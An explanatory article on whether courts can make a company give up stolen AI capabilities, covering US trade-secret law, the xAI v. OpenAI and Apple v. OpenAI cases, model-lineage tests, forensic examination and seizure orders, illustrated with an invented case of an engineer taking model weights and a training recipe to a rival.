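# Can courts make a company forget stolen AI capabilities?

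## What is taken, where it ends up and what a court can order

Trade-secret law lets a company sue a rival that unlawfully obtained its confidential knowledge. In the United States, the owner can seek money and ask a judge to order the rival to return what it took, stop relying on it and let someone check. AI developers have turned to such suits. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, from October 2026, attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and to the limited protection that other kinds of intellectual property give AI technology. A patent requires its owner to publish the invention. Copyright protects human expression, and it is doubtful whether that covers numbers produced by an automated training run.

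A court order to return what was stolen works well enough for a blueprint, but an AI developer's knowledge is harder to return. The rival may have trained a model with it before a judge hears the case, and some of it was never written down.

### What an AI developer keeps secret

The most valuable item is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With the code to run them, they are enough to reproduce everything the model can do. Whoever copies them avoids the large cost of producing them. GPT-5 reportedly cost more than $2 billion to develop, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a post by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. Copying costs almost nothing, because a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

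The source code for training a large model can take a team years to get right, because it has to split one calculation across thousands of processors, keep them in step and recover when some of them fail. People can also read code, which they cannot do with weights, so a rival's programmer can learn the developer's techniques from it and write something similar without copying a line.

The training recipe is the set of methods, settings and lessons from failed attempts that let a developer train a model well. It covers choices such as which data to show the model first, how much to adjust the model after each batch of examples and when to move from one phase to the next. A bad choice can waste weeks of computing. Much of a recipe would fit on a few pages, so an engineer who has worked with it every day can remember a good part of it.

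Developers guard their data and their records of failed experiments too. Anyone can collect text from the web, but a developer has also filtered it, paid specialists to write examples and worked out which sources improve the model. The records can save a rival computing time. Suppose a laboratory tried forty changes to its method and three helped. A rival with the records of those experiments can start with the three and skip the other thirty-seven, and nothing in the model it sells will show that it used them.

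All of this can leave a company at once, as in this invented case. An engineer resigns from Alder, an AI developer, and joins its competitor Birch. She brings a drive with the weights of Alder's best model and the training code, and she remembers the training recipe. Birch first trains Alder's model further on its own data and sells the result. It also trains a new model from random starting weights, following the recipe the engineer remembers.

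### What counts as a trade secret, and as misappropriation

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets private owners bring trade-secret claims in federal court. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, technical or scientific information can be a trade secret, including methods, processes and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have economic value of its own because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

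Sarah Tishler writes in the Beck Reed Riden post that weights and proprietary training methods "comfortably satisfy" this definition. This is a litigator's opinion, for which she cites a law-review article but no court judgment about stolen weights, though the wording of the statute supports her.

Whether training data counts as a trade secret is less certain. A California law requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training datasets, and Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block it, arguing that the information was a trade secret. In March 2026 the court refused a preliminary injunction. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), the court accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets but faulted xAI for describing its own in general, abstract terms. Alder would likewise have to specify which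 settings and lessons in its recipe are secret, and separate them from what every good engineer in the field knows.

The owner must prove misappropriation, which means wrongly acquiring, disclosing or using the secret. Acquiring a secret is misappropriation if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, such as theft, bribery, espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy. Disclosing or using it without consent is misappropriation if the person got it improperly, or knew or should have known that it came through someone who got it improperly or was bound to keep it confidential. Reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) and independent discovery are lawful.

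Possessing a secret and using it are therefore separate matters. The engineer committed a wrong when she copied the weights onto a drive to take to Birch, even if nobody ever opened the file. Birch also committed a wrong if it accepted the drive knowing what was on it. But the engineer learned the recipe at Alder with Alder's permission, so she breaks no rule by still knowing it after she leaves. She commits a wrong when she tells Birch's team about it or applies it there.

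Courts read "use" broadly. A company uses a secret if it relies on the secret to speed up its research, even if none of the secret appears in the finished product. Birch therefore used Alder's secret to make its new model, even though the model contains no number that Alder computed.

An employer is not automatically liable for an employee's wrongdoing. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over information that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself knowingly obtained or used the information.

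### Files, trained models and people

Once the knowledge is inside the rival company, it can settle in three places.

Files are the most familiar kind of stolen material. The engineer's drive holds one copy, but once a colleague loads the training code onto a shared server, more copies end up in the server's backups, on laptops, in email attachments and in messages where someone pasted a useful function. Each is an exact copy, so a search can find it by its contents, but it is hard to know where to look.

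Nobody can search the knowledge in a trained model that way. When Birch adapts Alder's weights, further training changes most of the numbers slightly. Soon hardly any match the originals exactly, though the model still owes most of its ability to Alder's training. No particular block of numbers is the stolen part. The new model is further removed from Alder's work, since Alder's recipe shaped how it learned but no one could find the recipe inside it.

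Models can also retain documents almost word for word. In a second post, Beck Reed Riden describes an experiment by researchers at Stony Brook University, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia Law School with 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. The researchers further trained commercial models, including GPT-4o, to expand plot summaries into full passages. The models then reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of a book that was left out of that training, with some unbroken runs of more than 460 words. The same prompts had drawn almost no verbatim text before the further training, but the book's text must already have been in the weights. Well-known books recur many times in training data, which helps a model memorize them, so a model would probably retain less of a confidential memo it was trained on only once. But a model may still contain a document even when it shows no sign of it.

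The third place a stolen secret can end up is in people's heads. The statutory definition covers information "whether or how stored", so a recipe that exists only in the engineer's memory can still be Alder's secret, but no court can delete it from there. She may not be able to tell which of her habits came from Alder and which from general experience, and each colleague she explains the recipe to will know it too.

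Knowledge also moves between these places. The engineer writes the recipe into a file, Birch uses the file to train a model, and an analyst studies the model and takes what they learn to the next project. An order that clears one place does little if the knowledge can return from another.

### From emergency order to final judgment

To sue, the owner must file a complaint within three years of discovering the misappropriation, or of when reasonable diligence would have revealed it. In urgent cases the owner asks on the same day for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order. Juries.AI did so when it sued a former co-founder on November 24, 2025. It asked the court to act before hearing his side, and the court granted the order, according to the record of *Juries.AI, Inc. v. Vincent Sheu* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

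In extraordinary circumstances, the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section lets a court go further and have federal officers seize property without warning the person who holds it. The owner must show, among other things, that the holder would evade an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The court keeps what the officers took and bars anyone from connecting a seized drive to a network. It must hold a hearing within seven days unless those affected agree to another date, and it can appoint a neutral expert, called a special master, to separate the secrets from everything else. This would be Alder's best chance of having the drive seized before Birch copies it, if Alder learns of the theft in time and can say where the drive is.

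According to the practitioners' text *Remedies for Trade Secret Misappropriation*, a restraining order typically lasts a number of days, until the court can consider a preliminary injunction, which typically holds until the case ends. A judge grants either of these orders because the owner is likely to win, but a permanent injunction, according to the same text, requires a final decision that the owner was right.

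Apple's suit against OpenAI, which concerns consumer hardware and not AI models, gives an idea of how quickly such cases move. Apple sued in July 2026 and had asked for a preliminary injunction by August 4, according to Reuters' *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The day before the October 14 hearing, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over documents faster. At the hearing, he said that he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI denies the accusations and has asked him to dismiss the case. It has also accused a former employee who returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Two weeks after the hearing, the judge ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its employees'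 devices and its recruiting, as AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported. About three months passed between the complaint and the hearing, and Birch could adapt Alder's weights in less time than that.

If the claim survives a motion to dismiss, the two sides exchange evidence and go to trial, unless they settle. An owner who wins can get a permanent injunction and money. The money covers the owner's losses plus any of the rival's gains not already counted in those losses, or else a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount, which could raise a $100 million award to $300 million, and can also award attorney's fees. Courts enforce their injunctions by punishing violations as contempt, according to Nelson Mullins' *Preliminary Injunction Hearings in Breach of Restrictive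 Covenant and Trade Secret Misappropriation*, a law firm's guide for employers.

The statute also lets a court require "affirmative actions" to protect the secret. Congress did not list these actions, so the phrase could cover many of the remedies discussed below.

| Remedy | What the rival must do | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Surrender drives and devices without warning | Files |
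| Order to stop use | Stop using the secret, often for a limited time | Use of the knowledge, wherever it sits |
| Return and deletion | Hand back copies and erase the rest | Files |
| Limits on staff | Keep an employee off certain work | People |
| Production injunction | Stop making a product from which nobody can separate the secret | The whole product |
| Model deletion | Destroy a model because of how the company made it, as US regulators have ordered | Models |
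| Clean-room rebuild | Rewrite the product with people who never saw the disputed material | Code and design |
| Inspection | Let an expert search devices, accounts or systems | Mostly files |
| Payment | Pay damages or a royalty | Nothing; the knowledge stays |

### Three tests of forgetting

A company may have "forgotten" knowledge in one sense but not in others. The tests that matter are whether it has stopped using the knowledge, whether the company still has it, and whether an outsider can verify both answers.

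A company still has the knowledge if it could start using it again without taking anything a second time. Suppose Birch withdraws the adapted model from sale and keeps a backup. It has stopped using Alder's weights, but it could resume in an afternoon. Now suppose Birch wipes every copy of the weights and the code while it keeps selling the new model. It still profits from Alder's recipe, and the engineer could supply the recipe again on request. The use stops only if Birch also retires the new model and keeps the engineer away from training work, and even then she would remember the recipe.

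Birch might also do all of this honestly and be unable to prove it. A forensic image, an exact copy of a device made for searching, can show that a file is on one laptop, but it cannot rule out a copy on another.

On the day of the October hearing, Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images of fourteen employees' devices. The promise covers only use of the secrets. The images could help show whether those fourteen people possess them, but hundreds of Apple employees have joined OpenAI. Apple had asked to inspect all devices and repositories that contain its secrets, which Davila called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the company would limit the search to a small number of former employees. Searching more devices would show more reliably who has the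 secrets, but it would also expose more of OpenAI's own confidential work.

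## Proving that the stolen knowledge was used

Alder might win an order against the engineer with a log of what she downloaded, but Birch is a separate defendant. Before a court will make Birch stop, delete or rebuild anything, Alder must show that Birch itself acquired or used the secret, or that the engineer used it in her job there. Even to survive a motion to dismiss, Alder must allege facts that make this plausible. The federal statute also lets judges act against threatened misappropriation, but California courts will not infer a threat merely because someone took a similar job with a competitor.

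Owners can often detect the theft of their knowledge because it happens on their own systems, but the knowledge is then used on the rival's systems. In older disputes, the use was often visible from outside the rival company. For example, a salesman might leave with a customer list, and his new employer would start calling the customers. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* gives the example of the design-software company Autodesk, which survived a motion to dismiss in 2015 by alleging that a rival's program had the same peculiar bugs as its own.

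It is hard to tell from a trained model how it got its abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", meaning that his company could not trace a model's answers back to what produced them. If the company that built a model cannot tell which part of the training gave it some ability, a competitor who can only type questions into it has little chance of showing that the ability came from a stolen file.

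### Eight departures from xAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. Nearly all of them joined OpenAI, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code to his own device. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li is dated August 28, and xAI sued OpenAI on September 24.

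On September 2, the court had already temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI could confirm the deletion of its material, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. This protected the code but weakened the second lawsuit, because Li never started work at OpenAI and xAI could not argue that he had used its code there. Still, an owner in this position can hardly wait for proof of use, because waiting lets the secret spread.

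In its October 2025 *Notice of Motion to Dismiss*, OpenAI argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or even knew of any secret. It said that Li had put the code in his own account, not on an OpenAI system, and that Fraiture had deleted his copies before he joined. xAI amended its complaint to assert that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training infrastructure.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026, but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She accepted that several employees had taken files at around the same time, and that two of them had been messaging the same OpenAI recruiter on an encrypted app. But xAI had offered no facts to suggest that the recruiter asked for the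 files. She also could not hold OpenAI responsible as an employer, because the employees took the files before they worked there and xAI had not shown that they used them afterwards. She reasoned that ruling otherwise would put a company at risk of liability whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files from an earlier job.

At the hearing, xAI's lawyers had said that they could not have evidence of OpenAI's role before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. xAI needed OpenAI's records to describe what OpenAI had done, but it had to describe what OpenAI had done before it could demand the records. This argument did not persuade Lin. When xAI then asked to pause the case for six months while it investigated, she refused, because a plaintiff should investigate before it sues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit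 Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's last version of the claim came down to one event, a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he disclosed how it had refined Grok 4 after the model's initial training, including its methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). To show that OpenAI knew it was hearing secrets, xAI asked the judge to accept a chain of inferences. Li had shown or read aloud a slide marked "confidential", OpenAI's engineers had understood the word to refer to xAI's information, and they had realized that the information was a trade secret. But the word could equally have referred to Li's own promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment process private.

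Lin also held that the claim would fail even if Li had disclosed secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *File first, pay later* explains that, under her reading of the federal statute, a company "acquires" a secret only if it does something to get it, and sitting through a candidate's presentation is only "passive receipt". Asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft either, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed the case on June 15 without letting xAI amend its complaint, saying that continuing would be "futile".

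This reading matters most for training recipes, which an engineer can explain in an hour. If Alder's engineer volunteers the recipe in her interview and Birch's team only listens, Alder has no grounds to sue Birch. Birch commits a wrong once it trains a model with the recipe, but the training happens on Birch's own computers, where Alder cannot see it.

xAI gave notice on July 13 that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay its legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. The request was for $1,041,859.90. OpenAI has to show both that the claim had no reasonable basis and that xAI brought it for an improper purpose. As evidence it cites a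 letter it sent before the suit, asking xAI for any facts behind the accusation, and a post about the suit that Elon Musk published before OpenAI's lawyers had a copy. Such awards are rare. The Ninth Circuit reversed one in 2019 because even a meritless claim does not prove a bad motive.

The dismissals concern only what xAI could allege, since the case ended before xAI could compare OpenAI's code or models with its own. They do show the risk of suing early, and Apple seems to have learned from them. Its July 2026 complaint against OpenAI alleges that a former Apple engineer kept a company laptop, got into Apple's network through a login bug and downloaded dozens of confidential files while he was working for OpenAI. Apple also alleges that an OpenAI executive told job candidates to bring "actual parts" to their interviews. If Apple can prove these acts, they are active acquisition, and Apple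 could hold OpenAI liable without tracing the files into a finished product. An AI developer would have no comparable acts to allege if its former employees had taken only what they remembered to a rival.

### Ten weeks and a radar

An owner can sometimes prove use without seeing inside the rival's systems. WeRide, a self-driving car company, did so in 2019 before Judge Edward Davila, in the federal court where xAI and Apple later sued OpenAI. It had sued its former chief executive, Jing Wang; its former hardware director, Kun Huang; and AllRide and ZZX, two related companies that were building a competing car.

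Huang had wiped the hard drive of one of his work laptops and reinstalled its operating system before he returned it, according to Jones Day's *Court Grants Rare Preliminary Injunction* (2019). He then became ZZX's vice president of technology. Ten weeks after his last day at WeRide, he appeared at an event in China where ZZX played a video of its car driving with nobody at the wheel, braking for pedestrians and changing lanes to pass slower vehicles.

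WeRide could not compare the two companies' code at that stage, so it relied on an expert, Matthew Walter, who thought nobody could have developed those abilities independently in ten weeks. He also noted that the rival's cars had their radar at the front center of the roof, where WeRide puts its own. Most other companies mount it on the front bumper or near the rearview mirror, Courthouse News reported. Walter said WeRide's source code would be useful only with the radar in the same roof position. Davila found this enough for a preliminary injunction against Huang, AllRide and ZZX, and noted that implausibly fast development can contribute to a finding of misappropriation.

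Neither fact would have been as strong alone. ZZX's speed suggested that it had help, but that help could have been software licensed from somebody else. Anyone on the street can see where a car's radar is, and copying a visible feature is lawful. Walter's claim that the code depended on the radar tied it to the theft. But Walter was WeRide's own witness, and at this stage Davila only had to decide who was likely to win.

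A trial might have tested the inference, but the defendants destroyed too much evidence. AllRide left an auto-delete setting running on its email server, which erased all company emails from before mid-March 2019. It discovered this in June and told the court roughly two months later, the night before a conference with the judge, according to Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) and Winston & Strawn's *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions*. The defendants also purged email accounts and wiped laptops and servers, and WeRide presented forensic evidence that AllRide had altered source code in violation of the injunction. The lost emails included weekly engineering reports, which would have recorded how the team built its software.

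Judge Davila called the destruction "staggering". He granted WeRide's motion for sanctions in *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, April 16, 2020). He struck the answers that AllRide, Wang and Huang had filed, entered default against them and made them pay WeRide's costs of bringing the motion. A party in default can no longer dispute the facts alleged against it, so WeRide no longer had to prove use. According to Crowell & Moring's *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* (2020), the two companies then settled, and no trial established whether WeRide's code was running in AllRide's cars.

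Davila's reasoning would help Alder with the adapted model. If Birch sold a top-ranked model a month after the engineer arrived, having bought far too little computing power to train one, Alder's expert could testify much as Walter did. Use would be harder to prove this way for the model trained on the remembered recipe, because the recipe might save Birch several months, and AI companies release better models so often that a gain of that size looks like ordinary progress. Alder would also need the equivalent of the radar, some peculiarity that makes sense only if Birch had Alder's information. In a language model, that could be an error that Alder's and Birch's models share and no other model makes, or a nonsense phrase that Alder planted in its training data and Birch's model can complete.

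### Testing whether one model descends from another

If a rival took the weights themselves, the owner may have statistical evidence. A lineage test measures whether one model was derived from another.

Comparing the internals of two models can help show whether one was built from the other, because training starts from random numbers. Inside each layer, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of values, and which position in the list stands for what depends on the random start. Two models trained from separate random starts end up with unrelated arrangements, even if their developers used the same data and settings. A finished model that is trained further mostly keeps the arrangement it already had.

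Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed, Rohith Kuditipudi and Percy Liang turned this into a test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They start by assuming that the two models are independent and ask how surprising the similarity between them would then be. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compare the two models' weights position by position and compute a similarity score.
2. Shuffle the positions in one of the models, making matching changes throughout so that it still behaves exactly as before.
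3. Compute the score again, and repeat with many different shuffles.
4. Count how many of the shuffled copies score at least as high as the original did.

If the models are independent, the original arrangement is just one more random arrangement, and its score should fall anywhere in the ranking. With *T* shuffled copies, of which *k* score at least as high as the original, the probability of a result this extreme by chance is at most

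*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *T*).

If none of 99 shuffled copies scores as high, *p* is 1 in 100, and if none of 999 does, it is 1 in 1,000. The owner can therefore choose the rate of false accusations in advance, which is unusual for forensic evidence. Zhu and her colleagues tried the method on all 210 pairs of 21 publicly available models, and it picked out every related pair. It still worked after models had been trained much further.

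However, this test requires both sets of weights, and Birch will not hand over its own unless a court orders it to. Birch could also easily shuffle the weights in its copy without changing the model's behavior, and the position-by-position comparison would then fail. The researchers built a second test for such cases, which matches up the models' internal signals before comparing them. It could identify which parts of one model came from another. But it gives no exact probability, so a lawyer could not quote an error rate for it as with the first test.

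Other tests require only sending prompts to the suspect model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena sent the same prompts to two models and counted how often their next words agreed. They compared that rate with the rate for models known to be unrelated, because any two competent models will often choose the same word. Across more than 600 models, 5 to 10 percent of the pairs that the test flagged as related were not, and it missed 10 to 20 percent of the pairs that were. The largest models tested had about 4 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of a leading commercial model. Those error rates might justify ordering Birch to let an expert inspect its weights, where a stricter test could confirm or clear the suspicion, but the result would not be strong enough evidence to justify destroying a product.

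A third method relies on the owner's records. Models remember the examples they saw late in training a little better than those they saw early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) measured the probability a suspect model assigned to each of the original developer's training examples, and checked whether these probabilities tended to be higher for examples the developer had used later. The developer had shuffled the examples at random, so an unrelated model should show no such pattern. The paper tested more than 40 adapted versions of open models, and for all but six, the probability of seeing the pattern by chance was around one in a hundred million or less. This would be strong evidence for Alder if it had kept its training order and if Birch's service revealed enough about the probabilities behind its answers, which many commercial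 services do not.

A positive result from any of these tests means that the models share an ancestor, which doesn't prove theft. If Alder and Birch had both built on the same freely available model, the tests would also link their models. Alder would therefore have to show that it built its own model from scratch, or that the models are more alike than the common ancestor explains.

None of these tests would detect the stolen recipe. Birch's second model began from new random numbers, so it is independent of Alder's in the sense they measure, and the results would correctly show that Birch did not copy the weights. Birch could even present them as evidence in its favor. (Tests for distillation, where a company trains a model on a rival's answers, look for different traces.) To prove that Birch used the recipe, Alder would need Birch's training logs, settings files and messages between engineers.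 It would be persuasive if these showed the same unusual settings in the same order as Alder's, with no record of the failed experiments that would normally lead to them. The weekly reports that AllRide lost were records of this kind.

### Who has to prove it

American courts have mostly required the owner to prove that a rival used its secret. In *Sargent Fletcher v. Able Corp.* (2003), a California appeals court held that the owner still has the burden of proof after showing that the rival had access to the secret and made something similar. The rival then has to produce some evidence that it developed the product itself, but it does not have to prove this, so the owner loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

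China changed this when it amended its Anti-Unfair Competition Law in 2019. The owner must first present preliminary evidence that reasonably indicates infringement. If it also shows that the defendant had a channel or opportunity to obtain the secret and uses substantially the same information, the defendant must prove that it did not infringe. Evidence that the defendant has disclosed or used the secret, or that there is a risk it will, has the same effect. The defendant must also prove that the information was not a trade secret once the owner has shown that it took measures to protect the information and that infringement is reasonably likely.

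Japan has a narrower rule. Its courts presume use when a company has wrongly acquired a production method and makes goods that the method would produce.

Under the Chinese rule, Alder could easily prove opportunity, since its engineer now works at Birch. Without Birch's records, it would still be difficult to show that Birch's recipe is substantially the same, so Alder would probably rely on the risk of disclosure, which the files on the engineer's drive would help it prove. Birch would then have to open its training logs to show where its methods came from. xAI might have got further under such a rule, since it could point to copied source code and to employees who moved to a direct competitor. It would still have had to persuade a court that this evidence showed more than wrongdoing by the employees themselves.

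The argument for shifting the burden of proof is that only the accused company has the records that could settle the question. A company that trained its model honestly should have records of dated experiments and failed runs. Lin, however, is concerned about the effect on hiring. If one new employee's misconduct is enough to make a company prove its innocence, the company may avoid hiring from competitors, and it may have to reveal its own methods to the rival suing it. A small company that keeps poor records could lose a case even if it took nothing.

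American judges can reach a similar result as a punishment, as Davila did when he entered default against AllRide, but only if the rival destroys evidence and gets caught. If a company keeps its logs intact and its engineers never wrote down where an idea came from, the owner still bears the full burden of proving that the stolen knowledge was used.

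## Finding and deleting the stolen files

The stolen files are the part of Alder's loss that a court can most easily undo. They are also Alder's evidence, so no one should delete them immediately. Examiners and lawyers usually freeze the evidence, copy it, search the copy, remove the stolen material and certify the result, in that order.

### From freezing to certifying

During the freeze, the accused stops using any device or account that may hold the files and switches off automatic deletion, such as the email setting that deleted AllRide's records. Ordinary use can also destroy evidence, because a laptop writes to its drive all day and the new data can overwrite traces of what its owner did last month.

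The examiner then makes a forensic image, a copy of everything on the drive, including the space that the operating system lists as empty. They connect the drive through a write blocker, which lets them read the data without changing it. Deleting a file often removes only the record of where it is stored, so its contents may remain in the "empty" space until something overwrites them. Modern solid-state drives often clear that space soon after a deletion, which makes recovery much less likely. The examiner also computes a hash of the original and of the image. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the data, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. If the two hashes match, nobody can credibly claim that the copy differs from the original.

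Because a cloud account has no physical drive to collect, the examiner needs the password to download its contents. The examiner also wants the provider's records of who logged in and which files they shared.

The examiner can hash Alder's own files and compare the results with the hash of every file on the image. This finds an exact copy even if the engineer renamed it, but misses a copy with one altered character, so the examiner also searches for distinctive function names, project code names and long passages of matching code. The computer's activity records are often as useful as the files. They can show when someone plugged in a USB drive, opened a document or uploaded a folder, so they might reveal that the engineer opened Alder's recipe in her third week at Birch even though the recipe is gone.

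How well a search works depends on what the engineer took. A one-terabyte file of weights is easy to notice, and sending it over a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours, which would probably appear in network logs. But if Birch stores each weight with less precision, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the file's hash will no longer match the original's. The recipe is harder to find, because if the engineer retyped its three pages in her own words, the search may have nothing to match.

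Once both sides agree on what the search found, the examiner erases it from the original devices or wipes the devices completely. The examiner then signs a declaration listing what they searched, found and removed. The examiner or the outside lawyers normally keep a sealed copy of the image until the case ends, since either side may need it at trial. The aim during the lawsuit is therefore to put the stolen files out of the rival's reach rather than to destroy every copy.

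### Why the accused may not delete alone

An engineer who erases the files as soon as she hears that Alder has sued, even to obey the law, would also erase the dates and activity records around them. Those records might be Alder's only evidence of whether she passed anything to Birch. Nobody could then confirm that she had erased every copy. Similarly, OpenAI has said that Jimmy Fraiture deleted his copies of xAI's code before he joined, but even if that is true, an outsider would need his device to check it.

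Judges therefore tend to forbid using and destroying the disputed files in the same order. In April 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers. The plaintiff alleged that its competitor had obtained confidential information while interviewing and then hiring one of its employees. According to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026), the judge barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying the material.

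### The order against Xuechen Li

On September 2, 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed a temporary restraining order against the former xAI engineer Xuechen Li that covers most of this procedure. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his personal devices and online accounts, for up to 14 days, so that an examiner could find and delete xAI's material. He also had to supply his passwords, help reset any he had forgotten, and return any of the material he had on paper. He could buy a new phone and open new accounts if he moved nothing into them from the old ones.

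Li had to list in writing every personal location, device and account where xAI's information was or ever had been. Judge Lin did not require him to swear to the list, but he had to answer xAI's written questions under oath within seven days and sit for a deposition (sworn questioning by xAI's lawyers) within ten. xAI could therefore ask him under oath about a device missing from the list, and lying in his answer would be perjury.

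The ban on deletion was broader than the duty to hand things over. Li could not delete or alter any document relating to the confidential information, or any email or message from accounts and devices he had used since February 26, 2024, the day he signed his confidentiality agreement with xAI. He could not wipe any device, even one he no longer had. Lin extended the ban to "forensic remnants", the leftover traces that an examiner might read. Material could be deleted only as a result of the examination.

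Lin used that agreement to define the protected material, so the examiner did not have to decide which files qualified as trade secrets. The order also barred Li from possessing or using "copies, derivatives, or materials created therefrom". If a judge used this wording against Birch, Alder could argue that it covers the adapted model as well as the original weights.

Li could not join OpenAI, or take a generative-AI role at any other competitor, until xAI confirmed the deletion. He also could not discuss generative AI with a competitor's employees or customers, which, read literally, would include anyone who pays for ChatGPT. These restrictions gave Li a strong reason to cooperate, but they also let xAI, which had an interest in keeping him away from OpenAI, decide when the search was finished. The order set no deadline for xAI's confirmation, although the order itself was due to expire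 on October 7 unless Lin extended it.

The examination also covered only accounts and devices that Li had created or used since he started at xAI, and it did not extend to OpenAI's systems. If he had sent a file to a colleague, the examiner could have found the sent message but could not have removed the colleague's copy.

### The right to stay silent

Stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime, and the Fifth Amendment protects a person from being forced to give testimony that could help convict them. Listing where the stolen files are comes close to confessing. Supplying a password can also count as testimony, because it may show that the person controls the account. Handing over a laptop can raise the same problem if it reveals that the laptop exists and belongs to the person.

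Lin allowed for this by giving Li one day to identify the parts of the order he would refuse to obey on that ground. She asked both sides for arguments by September 8 on whether she should compel him anyway. She said the bans on use, deletion and competing work did not appear to raise a Fifth Amendment issue, because Li could obey them without revealing anything.

A court can always order an accused engineer to leave the files alone, but it may not be able to make her say where they are. In a civil case, a judge or jury may hold her silence against her, which helps Alder win but doesn't help an examiner find the files. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so Birch would have to hand over its servers' records, even incriminating ones.

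### Seizure without warning

xAI dated its complaint August 28, and Li had until September 5 to surrender his devices. For those eight days he knew about the lawsuit, or could have known, and still had them. Someone determined to keep the files could have copied them to a drive that appeared on no list.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows a seizure without notice for such a person. The owner applies in secret, and it is not enough to show that an ordinary order would fail. Congress added further conditions:

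- The owner must be likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the target took it by improper means, or conspired to do so.
- The target must actually have both the secret and the property that the owner wants seized.
- The application must describe what officers should take and, as far as is reasonable, where it is.
- Immediate and irreparable harm must follow if the judge refuses. The harm to the owner must outweigh the harm to the target's legitimate interests, and substantially outweigh any harm to third parties.
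- The owner must not have publicized the request.

The owner and its agents may not help the federal officers carry out the seizure, because they could look through a competitor's papers. The judge can let an independent technical expert go with the officers if they request it. The judge must limit the order to the narrowest seizure necessary and specify when officers may act and whether they may force locks. The owner posts security, and the target can sue for damages if the seizure was wrongful or excessive.

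Seizure works well for a drive in the engineer's apartment. Once she has copied the weights to Birch's computing cluster, officers would have to remove or shut down machines that serve Birch's customers. If Birch rents the cluster, they would be seizing a cloud provider's equipment, and the harm to third parties would probably defeat the application. Alder would also need to know which machines held the weights. Seizure is therefore most useful in the short period between the theft and the first upload, when the owner may not yet have noticed the theft.

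### Searching a company: Apple and OpenAI

Li was one man with a limited number of devices. Apple's suit against OpenAI shows how much harder the same procedure becomes against a large company. That case concerns consumer hardware, and no court has decided whether anyone stole anything.

Apple accuses the engineer Chang Liu of downloading its files through a login bug. Apple's complaint (2026) says he spent eight years on some of its most sensitive products and left in January 2026. Apple also alleges, as Fortune (2026) reported, that he messaged an Apple colleague, Alyssa Peng, that his continued access was "so funny", and that Peng then helped him get more information through her own laptop. She joined OpenAI in April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Apple claims to have forensic evidence of Liu's access to its network folders, and messages on devices from employees whom OpenAI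 recruited. Apple could collect much of this evidence without OpenAI's help, but it could not see what happened to the files at OpenAI.

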